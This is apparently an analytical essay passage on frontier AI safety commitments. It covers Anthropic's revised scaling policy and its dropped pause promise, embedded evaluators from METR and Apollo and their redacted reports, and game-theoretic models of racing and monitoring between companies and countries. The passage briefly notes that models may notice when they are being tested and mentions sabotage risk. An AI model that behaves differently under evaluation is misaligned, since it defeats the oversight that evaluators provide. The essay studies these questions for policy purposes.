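Ambiguous test results meet this standard, because Anthropic learned something about measurement that it hadn't known in 2023. They justify better tests, or extra caution when results are unclear (which Anthropic says it applied), but not dropping the pause. Missing safeguards don't meet the standard, because a promise to pause until safeguards are ready is meant for that situation. Competition doesn't meet it under the 2023 wording either, but does under the 2024 wording.

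By this standard, Anthropic adapted its measurements and withdrew its promise to pause. Withdrawing a promise openly before the time comes to keep it is better than breaking it quietly, but anyone who had counted on the pause could no longer rely on it.

The timing also looks awkward. On 10 February, two weeks before the new version, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Version 3 then replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Crossing the old threshold would have required a written safety case, not necessarily a pause, and Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Still, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company replaced a threshold because it found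 a better one or because it was about to cross the old one.

A notice period would help with this. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it can loosen a promise without warning. If any loosening took effect only after, say, six months, the company couldn't use it to escape a commitment that was about to apply.

### Letting outsiders measure

A promise is also firmer if someone other than the promiser checks whether its condition has been met. Under version 3, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that rivals already create. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers need to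 judge the risk. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review, and it must now approve the reviewer.

In the autumn of 2026, companies went further and brought evaluators inside. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and much of the risk depends on how well the company monitors its systems. Models may also notice that someone is testing them.

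Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get access similar to an Anthropic employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

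That limit mattered in the first month. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which the main threshold in version 3 depends on. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

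OpenAI made similar arrangements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay could matter a lot if assessors find that a company has just passed a threshold.

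Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote this before METR's November report, whose frankness about the missing evidence counts somewhat in METR's favour. The point about authority still holds, because METR can tell the public that Anthropic has met a condition but can't make Anthropic act.

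### Legal force and money at stake

Laws in California, New York and the EU now require leading developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic meets these duties through a separate document, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. A company that writes the plan it is legally held to also has a reason to promise little. Williams and Freund argue that if the real problem is that no company can realistically stop alone, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic's chief executive has since called for legislation that includes speed limits.

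*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* recommends that companies post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The paper doesn't estimate how large the bond should be, but we can calculate this for the numerical example. Breaking the promise gained the company 21, so a bond worth more than 21 would make it pause even after the rival had caught up.

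That would be a mistake in this case, because the pause would let the rival win and leave the risk at 30%. Making a promise firmer can do harm if the promise has the wrong condition, so a government should decide how the promise depends on rivals before it adds penalties.

### Tying the promise to what rivals do

Suppose the two evenly matched companies in the example could pause together. Each would have an even chance of winning, with only a 15% risk of catastrophe, which is worth 0.85 × 70 = 59.5. If both raced, each would get 49, so both would gain by pausing. But a company that raced while the other paused would get 70, so each is tempted to cheat.

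A promise to pause for as long as the rival does removes the danger of pausing alone, if each company can see what the other is doing. If getting caught cheating puts a company back in the race, an outcome valued at 49, the company gains nothing by cheating once the chance of getting caught is at least 50%.

Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' safety has a similar form, but it applies only if *all* the relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. With five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of making that case, the condition would be met only about a third of the time. And if every company made the same promise, each could wait for the others to go first.

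Uncertainty about the danger makes cooperation harder still. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* cites climate change experiments in which players could avert a disaster if together they contributed enough money. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. The paper gives this as one reason to create a shared registry of response plans, which could help even without legal force. Its evidence comes from comparisons with other fields, not from a test with AI companies.

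Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which two companies race if the danger is low and can hold back if it is higher, also shows where the limits are. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of a racing company's speed, α the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard is the same however far ahead of safety the leader gets, there are three cases:

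- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a safe pace, because the faster growth in profits is worth more to them than the danger.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, a company loses by racing ahead even if its rival never notices.
- In between, they can hold back if each threatens to race forever once it sees the other speed up.

In this middle range, the threat works only if companies notice each other's progress in time, and they have less time the closer the hazard is to the lower limit. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a discount rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then imply that progress can stay hidden for at most 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9 without making cheating worthwhile, where the unit of time is arbitrary.

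Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to speed this up. In their model, evaluators make no difference when the danger is low, because no monitoring can sustain restraint, or when it is very high, because restraint doesn't need monitoring. Between these extremes, evaluators make restraint possible, but racing can still occur.

This also affects what evaluators need to publish. A rival has to know how fast Anthropic is moving but doesn't need to know its methods. An evaluator could confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without describing its methods, but a report that also omits the pace does little to stop a race.

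### Why a pause between countries gets harder to keep

Promises by one country alone can backfire in the same way as promises by one company. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign rival to the earlier pacing model. In this model, a ceiling on monthly hazard lowers the chance of catastrophe from the leading country's own AI from 75% to 65%. But if the rival keeps racing, the chance of a catastrophe from either country rises from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down most when AI is most dangerous, and the rival catches up. Compute floors, which spread the delay more evenly, lower the combined risk to 41%.

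If both countries pause, neither gains on the other. A 12-month pause that includes safety research lowers the combined risk to 29% if the leader pauses alone and to 27% if both pause. The leader would be overtaken if it paused alone for more than 12 months, but a joint pause can last longer, and a 24-month one lowers the risk to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the final level of AI. If the rival's development stays dangerous until it also reaches that level, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79%.

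Computing power keeps growing during a research pause, so the later a country secretly restarts, the faster it can move. The other country then has less time to notice and respond, even though the visible gap between them hasn't changed.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower would need to catch up | Detections per month needed to deter cheating | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
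|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The payoff from racing is 1, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The turning point follows from a few steps:

1. Before monitoring costs, cooperating is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and racing is worth 1.
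2. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or 32%.
3. If inspectors would detect cheating at a rate of m per month and have w months to do it, their chance of success is 1 − e^(−mw). This reaches 32% when mw is 0.383.
4. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Cooperation gains each of them 1.5 over racing, so they will pay for an m of at most 1.5/27, or 0.056.
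5. They therefore need at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months, to catch a cheat. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level after 18.9 months.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research extends the agreement to month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and so more valuable. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement again lasts only until month 10.9, which suggests that negotiators should try to limit new chips as well as research.

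Agreements are hardest between near equals. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. The two therefore couldn't sustain a pause at the original monitoring cost, but they could start one if monitoring cost half as much.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates could easily be wrong. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes it. In the main scenario, though, the leader would still reach the final level first after restarting. Monitoring can also deter cheating without reliably stopping it. At the minimum level, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

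The threat to restart may not be credible either. In Gan's scenario, a race at the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to stay paused than to join in. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly and the threat more credible. At the risk levels in this scenario, the countries can sustain the agreement only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

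These choices affect the pressure on monitoring less, because the time to respond shrinks in every version that has any at the start. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* has the United States and China pause for five years. For a pause that long, negotiators would have to schedule cheaper or faster monitoring for the later years, limit the growth of computing power, or agree on an earlier restart.
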